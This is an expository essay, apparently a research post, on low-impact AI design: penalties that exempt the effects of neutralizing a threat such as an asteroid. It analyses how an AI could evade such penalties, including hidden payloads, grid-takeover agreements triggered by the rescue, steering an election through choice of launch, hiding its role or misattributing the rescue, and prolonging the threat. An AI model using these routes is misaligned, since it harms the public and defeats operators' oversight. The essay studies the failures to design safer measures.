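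They call an AI of this kind a "probability pump". Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random process picks the stock if the AI is off. The operators later announce whether the chosen stock outperformed all the others. The probability of a favorable announcement is 1 in 1,000 without the AI and might be close to 1 with it. This increase doesn't add to R, because R compares only worlds in which the announcement was favorable. The AI can therefore raise the probability of success by any amount without penalty, provided that the world after success looks as it would have looked after a lucky guess.

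They also want the chance of success without the AI not to be too low. If a lucky success isn't especially strange, a world that closely resembles one isn't either.

Applied to the asteroid, the method would condition on T = 1:

R = |E(Y | a, T = 1) − E(Y | idle, T = 1)|

This looks almost the same as the controlled direct effect at T = 1, but conditioning selects the worlds in which the asteroid misses, while intervening makes it miss in the world as it is. The distinction hardly matters in the stock example, because the random draw is independent of the rest of the world. But an asteroid that misses without the AI's help misses for some reason, and learning that it missed is evidence for that reason. For example, astronomers may have miscalculated the orbit, or some country may have secretly built a deflection system.

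Suppose the asteroid would miss without the AI in 1 case out of 1,000, always because of such a secret system. Suppose too that these systems exist only where countries are in an arms race, so that Y is 70 in those worlds after a miss. The reference value is then 70. Worlds with a secret system are rare, so Y almost always ends very close to 100 under the clean plan, and the penalty is about 30. Y ends near 60 under the network plan, and the penalty is about 10. The worse plan again has the smaller penalty, as it did under the ordinary impact penalty. An intervention on T avoids this error because it makes the asteroid miss without changing the background factors. It doesn't add an arms race, so the reference value stays at practically 100.

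Designers could try to copy the random draw by having the laser fire at random coordinates when the AI is off, so that a lucky hit is unrelated to everything else. But if the chance of a lucky hit is one in a billion and the chance of a secret system is one in a thousand, the asteroid misses because of a secret system about a million times for every time it misses because of a lucky shot, and the reference value is still 70. The approach therefore works only if success by pure luck is common compared with success by any other means. This holds for a random draw from a list of a thousand stocks, but probably not for an asteroid on a collision course.

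### Two AIs and one laser

Armstrong and Levinstein's own proposal for the asteroid divides the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice supplies the x-coordinate for the laser and Bob supplies the y-coordinate. Alice's objective rewards it for the correct x-coordinate and penalizes its impact, but only in worlds where Bob is off. Bob's objective is the same with the roles reversed.

If Bob is off, the laser has no correct y-coordinate and misses. The asteroid then hits whether or not Alice gives the right answer, so giving it has almost no impact and earns the reward. The same holds for Bob if Alice is off. In reality both AIs are almost certainly on, so both coordinates are correct and the laser hits the asteroid. Together they save the planet, although each has met its own low-impact requirement. If Alice hid something dangerous in its coordinates or escaped to pursue other projects,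 that would usually change the world even with Bob off, so the penalty would cover it.

Alice can act as if Bob is off without holding any false belief. The designers make its utility nearly constant across all worlds where Bob is on, so its choices matter to its objective only if Bob is off, however unlikely that is. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this effective disbelief, meaning that an agent behaves as if an event could never happen.

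Designers who can make an AI act on an assumption it knows to be false might still split the answer between two AIs, because then nobody has to define what it means to deflect an asteroid without undue impact. The designers instead need a general definition of low impact, a way to switch each AI off, and a task that fails if either half of the answer is missing.

The scheme breaks down when the AIs can observe each other. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine Alice and Bob as robots that move around before aiming the laser. Alice has to act as if Bob were off while watching Bob at work. Alice's objective counts only worlds where Bob is off, and in those worlds what Alice sees must have some other, complicated explanation. Armstrong and Levinstein regard Alice's behavior from then on as undefined, and do not expect it to keep aiming the laser with low impact.

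A worse failure is possible even if Alice never looks. *High impact from low impact, continued*, one of Armstrong's posts on the scheme, points out that Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something entirely different if Bob is on. The robot satisfies the penalty, which applies only to the case where Bob is off, but Bob is on, so the robot does the other thing. Armstrong proposes requiring the robot to behave the same way in both cases. He suggests a test in which a hypothetical superintelligence examines Alice's output and tries to work out whether Bob's being on or off plays an important part in it. If it can't, then a robot that would be safe with Bob off is probably safe with Bob on.

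It is hard to turn this requirement into a rule. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a concept that means "nothing happens" if the other AI is off and "a nuclear war starts" if it is on. People find such a concept artificial, but there is no easy formal way to separate artificial concepts from natural ones. Armstrong tried to find one in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*. In it, Alice must write the robot's goals using variables whose probabilities change by no more than a factor of 100 depending on whether Bob is on. An accurate shot would be within the limit because it would lower the odds of an impact by a factor of about 10. The probability that the robot sees Bob at work would change by far more than the limit allows, so the robot's goals could not depend on what it sees.

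Discussion of the post revealed a serious gap in the limit, which would also allow a hundredfold rise in the probability of nuclear war. One reply proposes lowering the limit to a factor of 2 and exempting the deflection. Within a week, somebody either announces that the asteroid missed or doesn't, and the limit would apply only to probabilities conditional on that announcement. This brings back conditioning on success and the difference between a lucky miss and a rescue.

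### Harm that the asteroid would have erased

All these repairs leave Alice with a doomed reference world. When Bob is off, T is 0 whatever Alice does, so its penalty is in effect the controlled direct effect at T = 0:

R = |Y(a, 0) − Y(idle, 0)|

For the network plan, this is |0 − 0| = 0. If Alice built the control network as well as computing its coordinate, the network would add nothing to the penalty, because the asteroid ruins the planet anyway in the worlds that count for Alice.

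A forum commenter raised this objection with a more ordinary example. To buy more computing hardware, the AI starts a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money until it collapses. It recruits only people who would otherwise have saved the money and who won't want to withdraw any before the asteroid arrives. The investors would never miss their money if the asteroid hit, so they discover the loss only because the AI saved them. The commenter warned more generally that the AI must have no option with dire long-term consequences that an asteroid impact would prevent. Few actions meet that standard, because the end of civilization would prevent most long-term consequences.

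Vanessa Kosoy raises another worry, about the coordinates, in a comment on Armstrong's post *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). If people already have a formal model of the laser and the asteroid, they can give the problem to a system that only does mathematics, and they don't need Alice and Bob. If the AI has to work out the physics for itself, the "correct" x-coordinate could be one that works by influencing the world in a way nobody intended. So the scheme would be either unnecessary or unsafe for the task that Armstrong and Levinstein use to explain it.

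### The formula closest to the exemption

The total direct effect matches the rule most closely. It takes the plan's total effect, subtracts what neutralizing the threat would have done if the AI had otherwise stayed idle, and penalizes the rest. When the rescue might fail, the controlled direct effect at T = 1 is the safer penalty, because the AI cannot reduce it by letting the asteroid hit. The two penalties are equal for plans that are sure to work.

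Both assume that idling has a clear meaning, which it may not when there is more than one AI. Arbital describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over if the other does nothing. Each predicts that the world would be almost the same without it, so it counts its own impact as close to zero. If the second AI would build the control network whenever the first stays idle, the reference value for the first falls from 100 to 60, and its own network carries no penalty. Armstrong was the first to notice this problem. Designers could avoid it by treating all the AIs they run as one agent with one plan, so that idling means none of them acts. This wouldn't help with AIs that other people run.

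A saved reference world also differs from the real one in what people know. In the reference world, the asteroid misses and nobody has heard of an AI that deflected it, whereas in the real one, news of the rescue could change politics, investment and later AI development. These changes don't follow from the asteroid's miss alone, so a detailed model would count them as direct effects, and even the clean plan would have a penalty above 0. The AI could then lower its penalty by hiding what it did. Armstrong and Levinstein want to keep their AI in a sealed enclosure partly so that people can't see whether it is on, which would make its decisions the only source of impact, but an AI that has to push an asteroid off course would be hard to hide.

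Finally, both formulas need a value for Y(idle, 1), the state of the planet if the AI does nothing and the asteroid misses anyway. The asteroid could miss because its orbit was always slightly different, because a smaller rock knocked it aside, or because another country shot at it. Each possibility leads to a different world, and T = 1 does not specify which one the AI should use for comparison.

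## Choosing the variable that stands for a neutralized threat

Designers have to decide how much of the rescue T should describe, and every formula for the exemption depends on this choice. T could record only that the asteroid missed, or it could also record how far away the asteroid passed, what machines pushed it, and what happened to them afterward.

Suppose the designers replace T with a detailed variable M that records the full physical manner of the rescue. One of its values is "a spacecraft deflected the asteroid and then became a control network in orbit". The penalty based on the total direct effect is now

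R = |Y(a, M(a)) − Y(idle, M(a))|

For the network plan, the reference world is one where the AI stayed idle but the spacecraft and its network exist anyway. Y is 60 in both worlds, so the penalty drops from 40 to 0. The controlled direct effect is also 0, whatever value the designers fix M at. M already includes everything the plan does to the world, so A has no effect on Y through the direct path A → Y. The penalty therefore exempts anything the AI builds into its method.

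If T is a yes-or-no variable, the exemption does not cover the network. However, T = 1 is then consistent with many different worlds, and the formulas require a single value for Y(idle, 1).

Designers want a coarse T but a detailed outcome. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world with billions of variables because each added variable is one more thing the AI must leave undisturbed, and they expect hidden high-impact plans to become rapidly harder for the AI to find as the number grows. But the more detail the outcome includes, the more the worlds that fit T = 1 will differ in their outcomes.

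For an asteroid, a reasonable compromise is to let T record only the asteroid's path. In the reference world, the AI stays idle and the asteroid follows the path that the plan would have given it. The network is not part of that path, so the penalty is 40 again. The AI could still choose among the safe paths for their other consequences, but it can't exempt the network by including it in T. This compromise works because the asteroid and the spacecraft are separate objects, but in other tasks the tool is part of the result.

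### Self-replicating pink paint

Arbital gives the example of an AI told to paint all cars pink with as little impact as possible. The owners should notice that their cars are pink and get whatever benefit they wanted from it. If noticing counted as impact, the AI would have a reason to obscure people's vision. The designers therefore exempt the effects of the cars being pink.

The AI then paints the cars with self-replicating pink nanomachines, which keep replicating after the last car is done. Their spread is a consequence of the cars becoming pink, just as the owners noticing the color is. People are content with the owners noticing but not with the nanomachines spreading, but that is the kind of value judgment designers hoped to avoid by penalizing impact.

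T stands for the cars being pink. If T records the substance on the cars, the nanomachines are part of T and their spread is exempt. If T records only the color, the cars in the reference world must still be coated in something, and T doesn't determine what. A model can change an asteroid's position without specifying what pushed it, but it can't easily make a car pink without specifying the paint.

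### Multiple versions of treatment

Epidemiologists run into the same difficulty when one name covers treatments with different effects. In *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, VanderWeele and Hernán (2011) give the example of a patient who would live under one surgeon and die under another, so "the effect of surgery" has no single value for that patient. They therefore write the outcome as Y(a, k), where a is the treatment and k is the means of giving it. If every k leads to the same outcome for each patient, *treatment variation irrelevance* holds, and researchers can ignore the versions. This condition may hold for only some outcomes.

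Researchers can also define each version as a separate treatment, so that surgery by each surgeon has its own effect. VanderWeele and Hernán point out that this doesn't help a patient who has to decide on surgery without knowing who will operate. For an impact penalty, doing this amounts to replacing T with M, which exempts everything.

The inaction baseline avoids the problem because there is usually only one way to do nothing. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* (2026) makes this point about liver transplants. Donor livers vary in quality, so survival after a transplant depends on which liver the patient gets, but there is only one way not to get a liver. An exemption requires a world in which someone or something has removed the threat, which can happen in many ways.

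Spirtes and Scheines give a numerical example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Total cholesterol is the sum of HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. In their invented figures, total cholesterol is medium if one kind is high and the other is low. The risk of heart disease is 0.1 with high HDL and low LDL, but 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL. The effect of setting total cholesterol to medium therefore depends on which combination produces that level.

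They consider four ways a researcher can answer: report the whole range, put a probability on each version and average, reply "can't tell", or give one of the two numbers as if it were the only one. They call the last misleading, and note that a randomized trial of a cholesterol drug would produce that answer because the results would not show how much depended on how the drug works.

The same answers apply to the asteroid. Suppose there are ten ways to stop it. Nine leave Y at 100, and the tenth has a hidden payload that leaves Y at 30. Reporting the range doesn't help, because the distance from the reference world could then be 0 or 70 for any of the ten methods. Answering "can't tell" gives the AI no penalty to apply. Only averaging gives the method with the payload a different penalty from the other nine.

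Another option is to limit how the change may come about. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) proves when changing an average of other variables has a single effect. For example, one can lower the average of two quantities by 1 by lowering both by 1, or by lowering either one alone by 2. The effect on the outcome always has a single value if both quantities must change by the same amount, but if all such changes are allowed, it does only when both quantities affect the outcome equally. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) concludes that even the direction of causation between two coarse variables can depend on which actions are available.

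Some researchers don't think this kind of ambiguity disqualifies a variable. Hernán and Taubman argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is ill-defined until someone specifies the intervention, since exercise and liposuction may have different effects. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that under this rule epidemiologists would study only interventions and could no longer count states such as obesity or high blood pressure as causes. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl similarly holds that causal relations exist whether or not anyone can manipulate the variables.

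If Pearl is right, T can be a legitimate cause of Y. But calculating a penalty also requires the number Y(idle, 1), which comes from the equation for Y. To write that equation, the penalty's designers have to decide what sort of miss it describes, so they face the choice under either view.

### Comparing a plan with the typical method

Arbital suggests a way to tell the nanomachines from the owners' noticing without appealing to values. Most ways of painting cars pink lead to people seeing pink cars, and very few lead to machines that go on replicating. The designers could exempt the consequences that a typical way of doing the task would have and penalize the rest. Averaging over methods, as Spirtes and Scheines describe, turns this into a formula:

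R = |Y(a) − Σ w_m Y(idle, m)|

Here w_m is the weight on method m, and the weights add up to 1. If the ten ways of stopping the asteroid are weighted equally, the reference value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 30 = 93.

| Method | Resulting Y | Penalty against the typical method | Penalty with a fully detailed T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 7 | 0 |
| Hidden payload | 30 | 63 | 0 |

The ordinary methods now beat the payload by 56μ, whereas under a fully detailed T the AI has no reason to prefer them.

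Epidemiologists already use this kind of average. VanderWeele and Hernán discuss a study of how much coronary heart disease there would be if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. The researchers tried two versions of this change. In one, everyone who exercises less than that now exercises for exactly 30 minutes. In the other, which they call a representative regime, each of these people is assigned the exercise time of a randomly chosen similar person who already exercises for 30 minutes or more.

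Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, use the representative method for any yes-or-no event that stands for something more detailed. They draw the detailed value from its usual distribution, given that the event happens. They explain that the minimal change is a poor choice because values just on either side of a threshold have almost the same effects. The smallest change that turns an asteroid impact into a miss might leave the asteroid skimming the atmosphere, and a planet where that has just happened is a poor baseline for a planet without an asteroid threat.

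Drawing the asteroid's path this way is still an intervention, so it doesn't introduce the arms race that distorted the reference value when we conditioned on success.

### The charge for being safer than typical

The ordinary methods in the table receive a penalty of 7, although nothing is wrong with them, because they are better than the average method. If the AI deflects the asteroid cleanly and then does 7 points' worth of damage, Y ends at 93, the penalty is 0, and the AI's utility rises from v − 7μ to v. The AI therefore has an incentive to offset again, though a much weaker one than under an ordinary impact penalty.

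Arbital objects to the typical-method proposal with the example of an AI told to shut down a nuclear plant. The operators would want the AI to err on the side of preventing a release of radioactivity, not to aim for the typical consequences of a shutdown. If some ordinary ways of shutting down a plant leak a little, the proposal would penalize an AI that leaks nothing, because that outcome departs from the average.

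Designers could penalize only results that are worse than the reference:

R = max(0, 93 − Y(a))

The penalty is then 0 for the ordinary methods and still 63 for the payload. The AI no longer gains by doing 7 points of damage, but it doesn't lose by it either. The larger drawback is that the designers must know which direction of change is worse. They know this for Y, because it is an index of how well the world is doing, but neither direction is worse for the air pressure in Dhaka. To use the one-sided formula with billions of variables, designers would have to judge each one.

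Using the median outcome instead of the average requires no such judgments. The median of the ten outcomes is 100, so the penalty is 0 for the ordinary methods and 70 for the payload. A fault in only a few methods doesn't affect the median, but a fault in most of them does. If six of ten ways to shut down the plant cause a leak, the median outcome is a leak, and the AI is penalized for avoiding it. The median is therefore suitable only for tasks that people usually do well.

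### Who sets the weights

Arbital also raises, but doesn't answer, the question of what measure over the ways of fulfilling a task would make "most" precise. If every method gets equal weight, the result depends on how somebody divides the methods. Suppose an engineer lists the payload method as eleven variants that differ only in the color of the casing. With twenty methods in total, the reference value is (9 × 100 + 11 × 30) / 20 = 61.5. An ordinary method now gets a penalty of 38.5, and the payload gets only 31.5. In general, if the payload's variants have a combined weight of q, the penalty is 70q for an ordinary method and 70(1 − q) for the payload, so the worse method gets the smaller penalty whenever q is above one half.

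Weights could come from past practice, as they do by default in medicine. VanderWeele and Hernán point out that a finding like "treatment is on average better than control" always refers to the current policies for assigning versions. It can be true even if a version of the control that doctors rarely use would do better for the whole population than every version of the treatment. Hospital records show which surgeons operate and how often, but nobody has ever had to divert an asteroid on course for the Earth, so there are no such records for that.

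A list drawn from human practice would also leave out any method that the AI invents. This is a limited problem, because an unlisted method is still compared with the familiar ones instead of being exempt. For example, if the payload method is missing from the list, the reference value is 100 and the payload method receives a penalty of 70. However, the comparison also penalizes an invented method that leaves the world better than every familiar method would.

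The weights can't come from the AI's own choices. If w_m were the probability that the AI uses method m, an AI that was certain to use the payload would put all the weight on it. The reference value would then be 30 and the penalty 0, as with a fully detailed T.

In causal modeling, people make this decision. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires the modeler to state how each high-level intervention happens at the lower level. For example, the modeler might state that total cholesterol changes only through a restricted set of diets with comparable effects on HDL and LDL.

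Designers of a protective AI could do the same. They could study a few ways of deflecting an asteroid and approve only those with nearly the same consequences. "The threat is gone" would then have nearly one meaning, and the exact weights would hardly matter. The AI would not be free to invent a method, which is a serious loss if none of the studied methods would work. But a list of approved methods is far shorter than a list of everything the AI should leave alone.

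### A mandate against every catastrophe

All of this is harder if the mandate covers a class of threats. Suppose the AI has to prevent any global catastrophe. T is then 1 only if there is no asteroid impact, nuclear war, engineered pandemic or other disaster on that scale. The later course of politics, science and industry depends on whether any of these happens, so far more of the world is downstream of this T, and the exemption covers more effects.

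The broad mandate also changes what counts as a method. The control network was something extra when the task was to stop one asteroid, but watching every laboratory and army from orbit is one way to make sure that none of them ever causes a catastrophe. Suppose that eight of ten equally weighted methods involve such a network and leave Y at 60, while the other two leave it at 100. The reference value is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68, so the penalty is 8 for a method with the network and 32 for a method without it. The penalty therefore favors the network. Using the median as the reference strengthens this effect, because the penalties become 0 and 40.

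The reference world also becomes much harder to describe. A modeler can move one asteroid and leave everything else unchanged, but a world in which the AI stays idle and no catastrophe of any kind ever occurs requires changing the behavior of many people and institutions. Different changes lead to very different worlds. For example, a century could pass without an engineered pandemic because governments closed the laboratories or because nobody happened to try to make one.

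The scope of the threat also affects how long the exemption lasts. An asteroid passes on a known date, after which T is settled and the AI can withdraw. But a mandate to prevent all catastrophes never ends, so anything the AI keeps running to hold T at 1 stays on the exempted path permanently.

Designers can limit the damage by naming each threat and giving it its own variable and reference world. The exemption for the asteroid then covers only the effects of the asteroid missing Earth. Threats that nobody thought of get no exemption, and the variables may affect each other, which gives many more ways to divide the total effect. Even so, a short list of narrow exemptions seems much safer than one broad exemption, because the broad one can give the most intrusive plan the lowest penalty.

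### Listing the permitted consequences

Designers can list the consequences they permit instead of deriving the exemption from T. Zhang, Durfee and Singh developed a version of this for agents whose environment consists of separate features, such as whether a door is open. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, the agent may change only the features that the user has explicitly permitted. It can ask about a few others, and it chooses questions that minimize the most it could lose by not asking about the rest. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the agent asks about as few side effects as it can before it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

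A household robot may need permission for only a handful of changes, but nobody can list everything that follows from saving a planet.

A list is more useful when combined with a saved reference world. That world already contains the survivors and their later lives, so the list has to cover only the remaining acceptable differences, such as people learning about the rescue. If the designers list public knowledge of the rescue, the AI no longer has a reason to hide what it did. But they would have to decide how far the permission extends, since the news could affect elections and markets for decades.

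Arbital warns that lists could also give an AI working on a series of tasks an incentive to influence its programmers to approve more consequences, or to favor plans whose consequences it expects them to approve by mistake.

### Reporting large effects to the operators

Arbital's entry suggests using an impact measure more modestly, to show the operators all the large effects of a plan, sorted by size, before the AI carries it out. The operators then make the value judgments that the formula can't make.

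This solves part of the problem with typical methods. In the asteroid example, the payload method's report would begin with a gap of 63 points, while an ordinary method's report would show a gap of 7. Operators could see at once that the 7 points come from the method being better than average, and approve the plan. The nuclear plant's operators would also approve a shutdown that released less radioactivity than usual. The weights now only have to be accurate enough to put the payload near the top of the report.

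The level of detail of T still matters. If T is fully detailed, the payload has an effect of 0 and doesn't appear in the report.

Reports also take time and attention, and the operators need to understand them. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, note that human feedback on side effects is often expensive, and that how fast an agent learns from it depends on how the agent represents its situation. They instead had people make small changes to the agent's surroundings to reduce the harm from its side effects. That suits a robot in a building, but people can't rearrange a planet in advance for a rescue whose side effects they don't know.

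An agent can reduce the number of reports it needs to make by learning from the answers. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes how an agent can use several kinds of human feedback to learn a penalty for side effects. It defines these side effects as immediate, which would exclude a payload that starts working ten years after the asteroid has passed. Krakovna and her coauthors wrote in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) that it was unclear how well an agent could learn from human oversight to avoid side effects.

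### Whether people can teach an AI the right categories

In the discussion attached to *Low impact*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who created the Arbital entry, worries that trying to teach an AI the category of everything it should avoid will fail. He doubts that there is a simple concept that an AI could learn from examples and that would both leave room for a pivotal act and hold up when a powerful optimizer searches for exceptions to it. His worry doesn't depend on people having to write the category out as a list.

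The participant who proposed predicting human objections replies that the AI doesn't need to learn the difficult concept of an important change perfectly. If it can learn only the simpler concept of a big change, and 1% of big changes are important, a reasonable learner will predict at least as well as if it gave every big change a 1% chance of being important. So an AI that learns to predict objections should do at least as well as one that is taught a measure of impact and then made to avoid or flag whatever scores high. The participant adds that learning has a better track record than working things out by hand, that it fits existing systems more easily, and that low impact doesn't seem to have a clean theoretical definition.

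Yudkowsky gives two reasons for working on an explicit definition anyway. Designers may want to limit an AI's intelligence, in which case they can't assume it will learn whatever they need. And if low impact has an understandable core, they can check what the AI has learned. Without that check, the AI may have learned an odd generalization that works until its options expand and then fails, as an image classifier fails on certain patterns of static. He considers safety systems that nobody fully understands "nigh-inevitable recipes for disaster".

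They disagree partly about which cases matter. The argument about big and important changes shows that a learner can do well on average, over cases like those it has learned from. But a planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest score, which may be the one plan in a thousand that the predictor has wrongly passed. The other participant recognizes this difficulty and says the change that matters most is the move from a weak agent with simple plans to a smarter one with cleverer plans, including plans it has optimized to look low-impact.

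Learning may be most useful for setting an exemption's weights. People have never diverted an asteroid from a collision course, but they could judge many proposed methods, and a predictor trained on their judgments could estimate which methods they would regard as ordinary. The designers would have to train the predictor before the AI starts planning and keep it fixed afterward, so that the AI can't influence which methods count as ordinary. They could also inspect the resulting reference world. If they found a reference value of 30 for a planet that the asteroid had missed, they would know that the predictor had gone wrong.

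## How unrelated effects can be routed through the exempted path

Under every version of the exemption, the AI isn't penalized for what follows from the threat being gone, so it can reduce its penalty by making other effects depend on the threat being gone too. One way is to hide a payload in the method of deflection, but a plan can also use an ordinary method and still pass unrelated effects along the exempted path. The AI's reward u depends only on T, so even if it doesn't value those effects for their own sake, it has a reason to use any arrangement that makes the deflection slightly more reliable or lowers the penalty on something it was going to do anyway.

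### Devices and agreements that wait for the rescue

Suppose the AI gets the companies that run the world's power grids to sign an agreement. On the day the asteroid misses, control of the grids passes to the AI, which leaves people 30 points worse off. Let D be 1 if the agreement exists and 0 if it doesn't. If the plan is otherwise clean,

Y = 100T − 30DT

The AI's plan affects D, and D affects Y only when T is 1. Anyone who inspected the AI's work before the rescue would find a signed document but no harm.

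The pure direct effect is 0, because both planets being compared are struck and the agreement never takes effect on either. The penalty for Alice and Bob leaves out the agreement's effect for the same reason. The total direct effect and the controlled direct effect at T = 1 are both |70 − 100| = 30. An ordinary impact penalty is lower with the agreement, since the total effect is 70 with it and 100 without it.

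The agreement has the same form as the artificial concept described by Armstrong and Levinstein, under which nothing happens if the other AI is off and a nuclear war starts if it is on. They compare the difficulty of ruling out such concepts to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Until that date, every green emerald that anyone examines fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The form of a definition doesn't reveal which concept is natural. We have to mention a date to define "grue", but someone who started with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green".

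If the mechanism depends on T, a penalty with a saved reference world needs no test for artificial concepts, because it evaluates the plan at T = 1, where the nuclear war happens, and counts the whole loss. Mechanisms with other triggers can still avoid the penalty. For example, if Y covers the fifty years after the rescue, an agreement that takes effect in year fifty-one adds nothing to the penalty.

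Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures could help with this because it covers traces of the AI, not just harm. They imagine an ideal reasoner who receives randomly chosen facts about the world at some later time, perhaps 50 years on. The AI's impact is high if a small share of those facts is enough for a tenfold shift in the odds that the AI was ever turned on. A signed agreement or a buried device is a trace even before it does anything. However, the measure also counts harmless traces, and an AI that has pushed an asteroid off course leaves many of them.

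Using a saved reference world also changes how useful mechanisms are penalized. A timer that shuts the AI down after the miss and brings its spacecraft out of orbit moves the world toward the reference and lowers the penalty. But a fund that rebuilds evacuated towns after the miss raises Y above 100, which adds to the penalty unless the designers list the fund as permitted or penalize only losses. If two countries have already agreed to resume a war once the asteroid has passed, the war also happens in the reference world, so the exemption covers it and the AI would be penalized for talking them out of it.

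### Choosing among ordinary methods

Suppose the AI can launch from any of four sites, on any of sixteen dates, and push the asteroid in any of sixteen directions. It then has 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 ways to carry out the rescue. Suppose they are all equally typical and reliable. Picking one is equivalent to answering ten yes-or-no questions, so the AI has 10 bits of choice.

Each way also has small, accidental effects on the world. A launch closes a road or disturbs the air. Naiff and Goel point out that even lifting a finger affects the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 ways leads to a certain candidate winning a close election, and this lowers Y from 100 to 60. A random choice has about a 0.1% chance of producing that result. An AI that can predict the result can make it nearly certain by choosing that way, and nobody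 would find the method suspicious.

Armstrong and Levinstein discuss a similar case, in which an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for the candidate who wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't think this should count as high impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung such an election. They propose counting only the changes that the AI can predict beforehand. This seems right for an AI that has no idea how apricots will affect the vote, but an AI that does know is choosing the winner when it chooses the breakfast. They note that their approach is easier when the AI has difficulty predicting an event, so this route becomes more useful to the AI as its predictions improve.

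The AI can choose freely only among the ways that succeed, so tasks that are easy to do in many ways give it the most room. In the stock example, only one stock in a thousand outperforms all the others, so the AI has no choice left once it picks that one. If half of the 1,024 ways deflected the asteroid, the AI would use one bit on success and have nine left to choose among the 512 that work.

The AI also can't be sure that a suitable way exists. If each of the 1,024 ways independently had a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing the election result, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%. For a result that each way had a 1 in 200 chance of producing, it would be over 99%.

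If T records only whether the asteroid misses, and Y reflects the election, the total direct effect gives a penalty of 40. Comparing the plan with the typical method gives nearly the same penalty. But the designers may have let T record the asteroid's path, in which case the same path occurs in the reference world. The sixteen directions lead to sixteen paths, so the exemption covers anything that follows from the choice among them, and the AI can use four bits without penalty. It might, for instance, send the asteroid brightly across one country's sky on the eve of the vote. If the designers have instead approved a list of methods and exempted them completely, the AI can use all ten bits without penalty.

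The measure built from billions of variables has another weakness. Suppose the reference world uses one of the 1,024 ways at random, and each leads to a slightly different combination of values. Every combination then has a probability of 1/1,024 in the reference world, and the AI's plan makes one of them certain. R is therefore 1 − 1/1,024, or about 0.999, whichever way the AI chooses, so the harmful choice is penalized no more than the harmless ones. If the variables were coarse enough that the 1,023 harmless ways all gave the same values, R would be about 0.001 for those and 0.999 for the harmful one. But designers would have to find variables that change with the election and not with the launch date, so they would again have to decide which differences matter.

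The best remedy is a lottery. The AI lists the acceptable ways and a random draw picks one, which returns the chance of the election result to 1 in 1,024. If the AI may first narrow the list to the 32 most reliable ways, it keeps five bits and can raise that chance to at most 1 in 32. This resembles quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from its best-rated actions instead of taking the best one. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* objects that such an agent will still sometimes take harmful actions. This objection is weaker here, because the lottery only has to stop the AI from steering toward a particular side effect.

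The lottery's more serious drawback is that it is less reliable. If the best method fails once in 1,000 attempts and the average method once in 100, the lottery makes losing the planet ten times as likely. It also leaves the AI free to make thousands of smaller choices during the mission.

### Reactions to the rescuer

When an asteroid misses, evacuated people go home, markets recover and space agencies cancel their own missions. All this would also happen after a lucky miss, so the exemption should cover it. If people know that an AI deflected the asteroid, they may react to that as well. They may give the AI more authority out of gratitude or come to depend on it, or governments may stop paying for telescopes and rockets because the AI seems able to handle asteroid defense. Suppose these further reactions lower Y from 100 to 85 even though the AI does nothing harmful itself.

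Representing them in the graph requires another variable, K, for what people believe about who saved them. The plan affects K, and K affects Y, but only if T is 1, because no one survives a failed rescue to feel grateful. The pure direct effect is therefore 0, while the total direct effect and the controlled direct effect at T = 1 are both 15 in size. The penalty gives the AI a reason to hide its role, but also a reason to urge governments to keep their telescopes.

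Designers might permit public knowledge of the rescue so that the AI has no motive to hide it. If the permission covers everything people do with that knowledge, it also exempts their dependence on the AI, which the AI can then cultivate without penalty.

A narrower approach is to change who does the rescuing in the reference world. Suppose a human space agency publicly deflects the asteroid in that world, and Y is 95 because people relax their defenses somewhat after any successful rescue. The penalty is then |85 − 95| = 10, which covers only people's reactions to the rescuer being an AI. But the AI could bring this penalty to 0 by making people believe that the agency deflected the asteroid. The operators could prevent this by announcing the AI's role before the mission starts. The 10 points would then be a fixed penalty for acting at all, which does no harm unless μ is so large that the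 AI prefers to stay idle.

People react to inaction too. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the AI's start signal failed, its operators would probably doubt their own estimates and try again. Similarly, if a protective AI stayed idle while an asteroid approached and then missed by luck, the public might demand that someone dismantle it. That reaction would be part of Y(idle, 1) and would therefore affect the penalty for every plan. A reference world in which nobody expected an AI to act would be better, though it would be further from the real one and harder to model.

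### Keeping the threat alive

The AI could also prolong the threat to keep the exemption available. Suppose it pushes the asteroid into an orbit that misses the Earth this year but threatens it again every ten years. If T records the asteroid's path, the reference world contains the same orbit, so neither the total direct effect nor the controlled direct effect counts it. Each return requires another rescue, which is also exempt. An AI that earned v for each rescue would prefer this orbit to a permanent deflection. It could also gain from delay if it held emergency powers until the asteroid passed.

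Designers could define the threat as it stood on the day they assigned the task, and set T to 1 only if the asteroid stays clear of the Earth for, say, a thousand years. Dangers that the AI creates would get no exemption. But the thousand-year requirement would penalize some legitimate plans. If the first push could only delay the impact by ten years while a second was prepared, the planet's survival during those years would count as a side effect.

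### Splitting the plan into steps

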